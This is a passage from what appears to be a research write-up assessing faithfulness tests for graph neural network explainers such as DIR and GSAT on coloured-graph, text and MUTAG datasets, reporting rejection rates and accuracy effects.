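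The settings probably made the problem more common. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and on the coloured graphs the experiment reduced that share from 50% to 1%. Such a small explanation can't contain all the nodes the network has to count, so the network must either encode the result or lose accuracy. Its accuracy fell by only about two points.

The results for MUTAG are less certain. The marked atoms alone indicate little about mutagenicity, but as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge, these explanations are hard to judge by eye without fully knowing the task. Some of the rejections may also come from the network's response to incomplete molecules.

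GSAT's perfect score of zero on the texts is for explanations that exclude nothing. On the coloured graphs, its explanations leave out too much. A single blue node can't show which colour has the majority, even though it looks like a sensible reason for the answer "more blue than red". In one training run, the keep test rejected fewer than 1% of these explanations, while EST rejected 59% because deleting other nodes changed the prediction.
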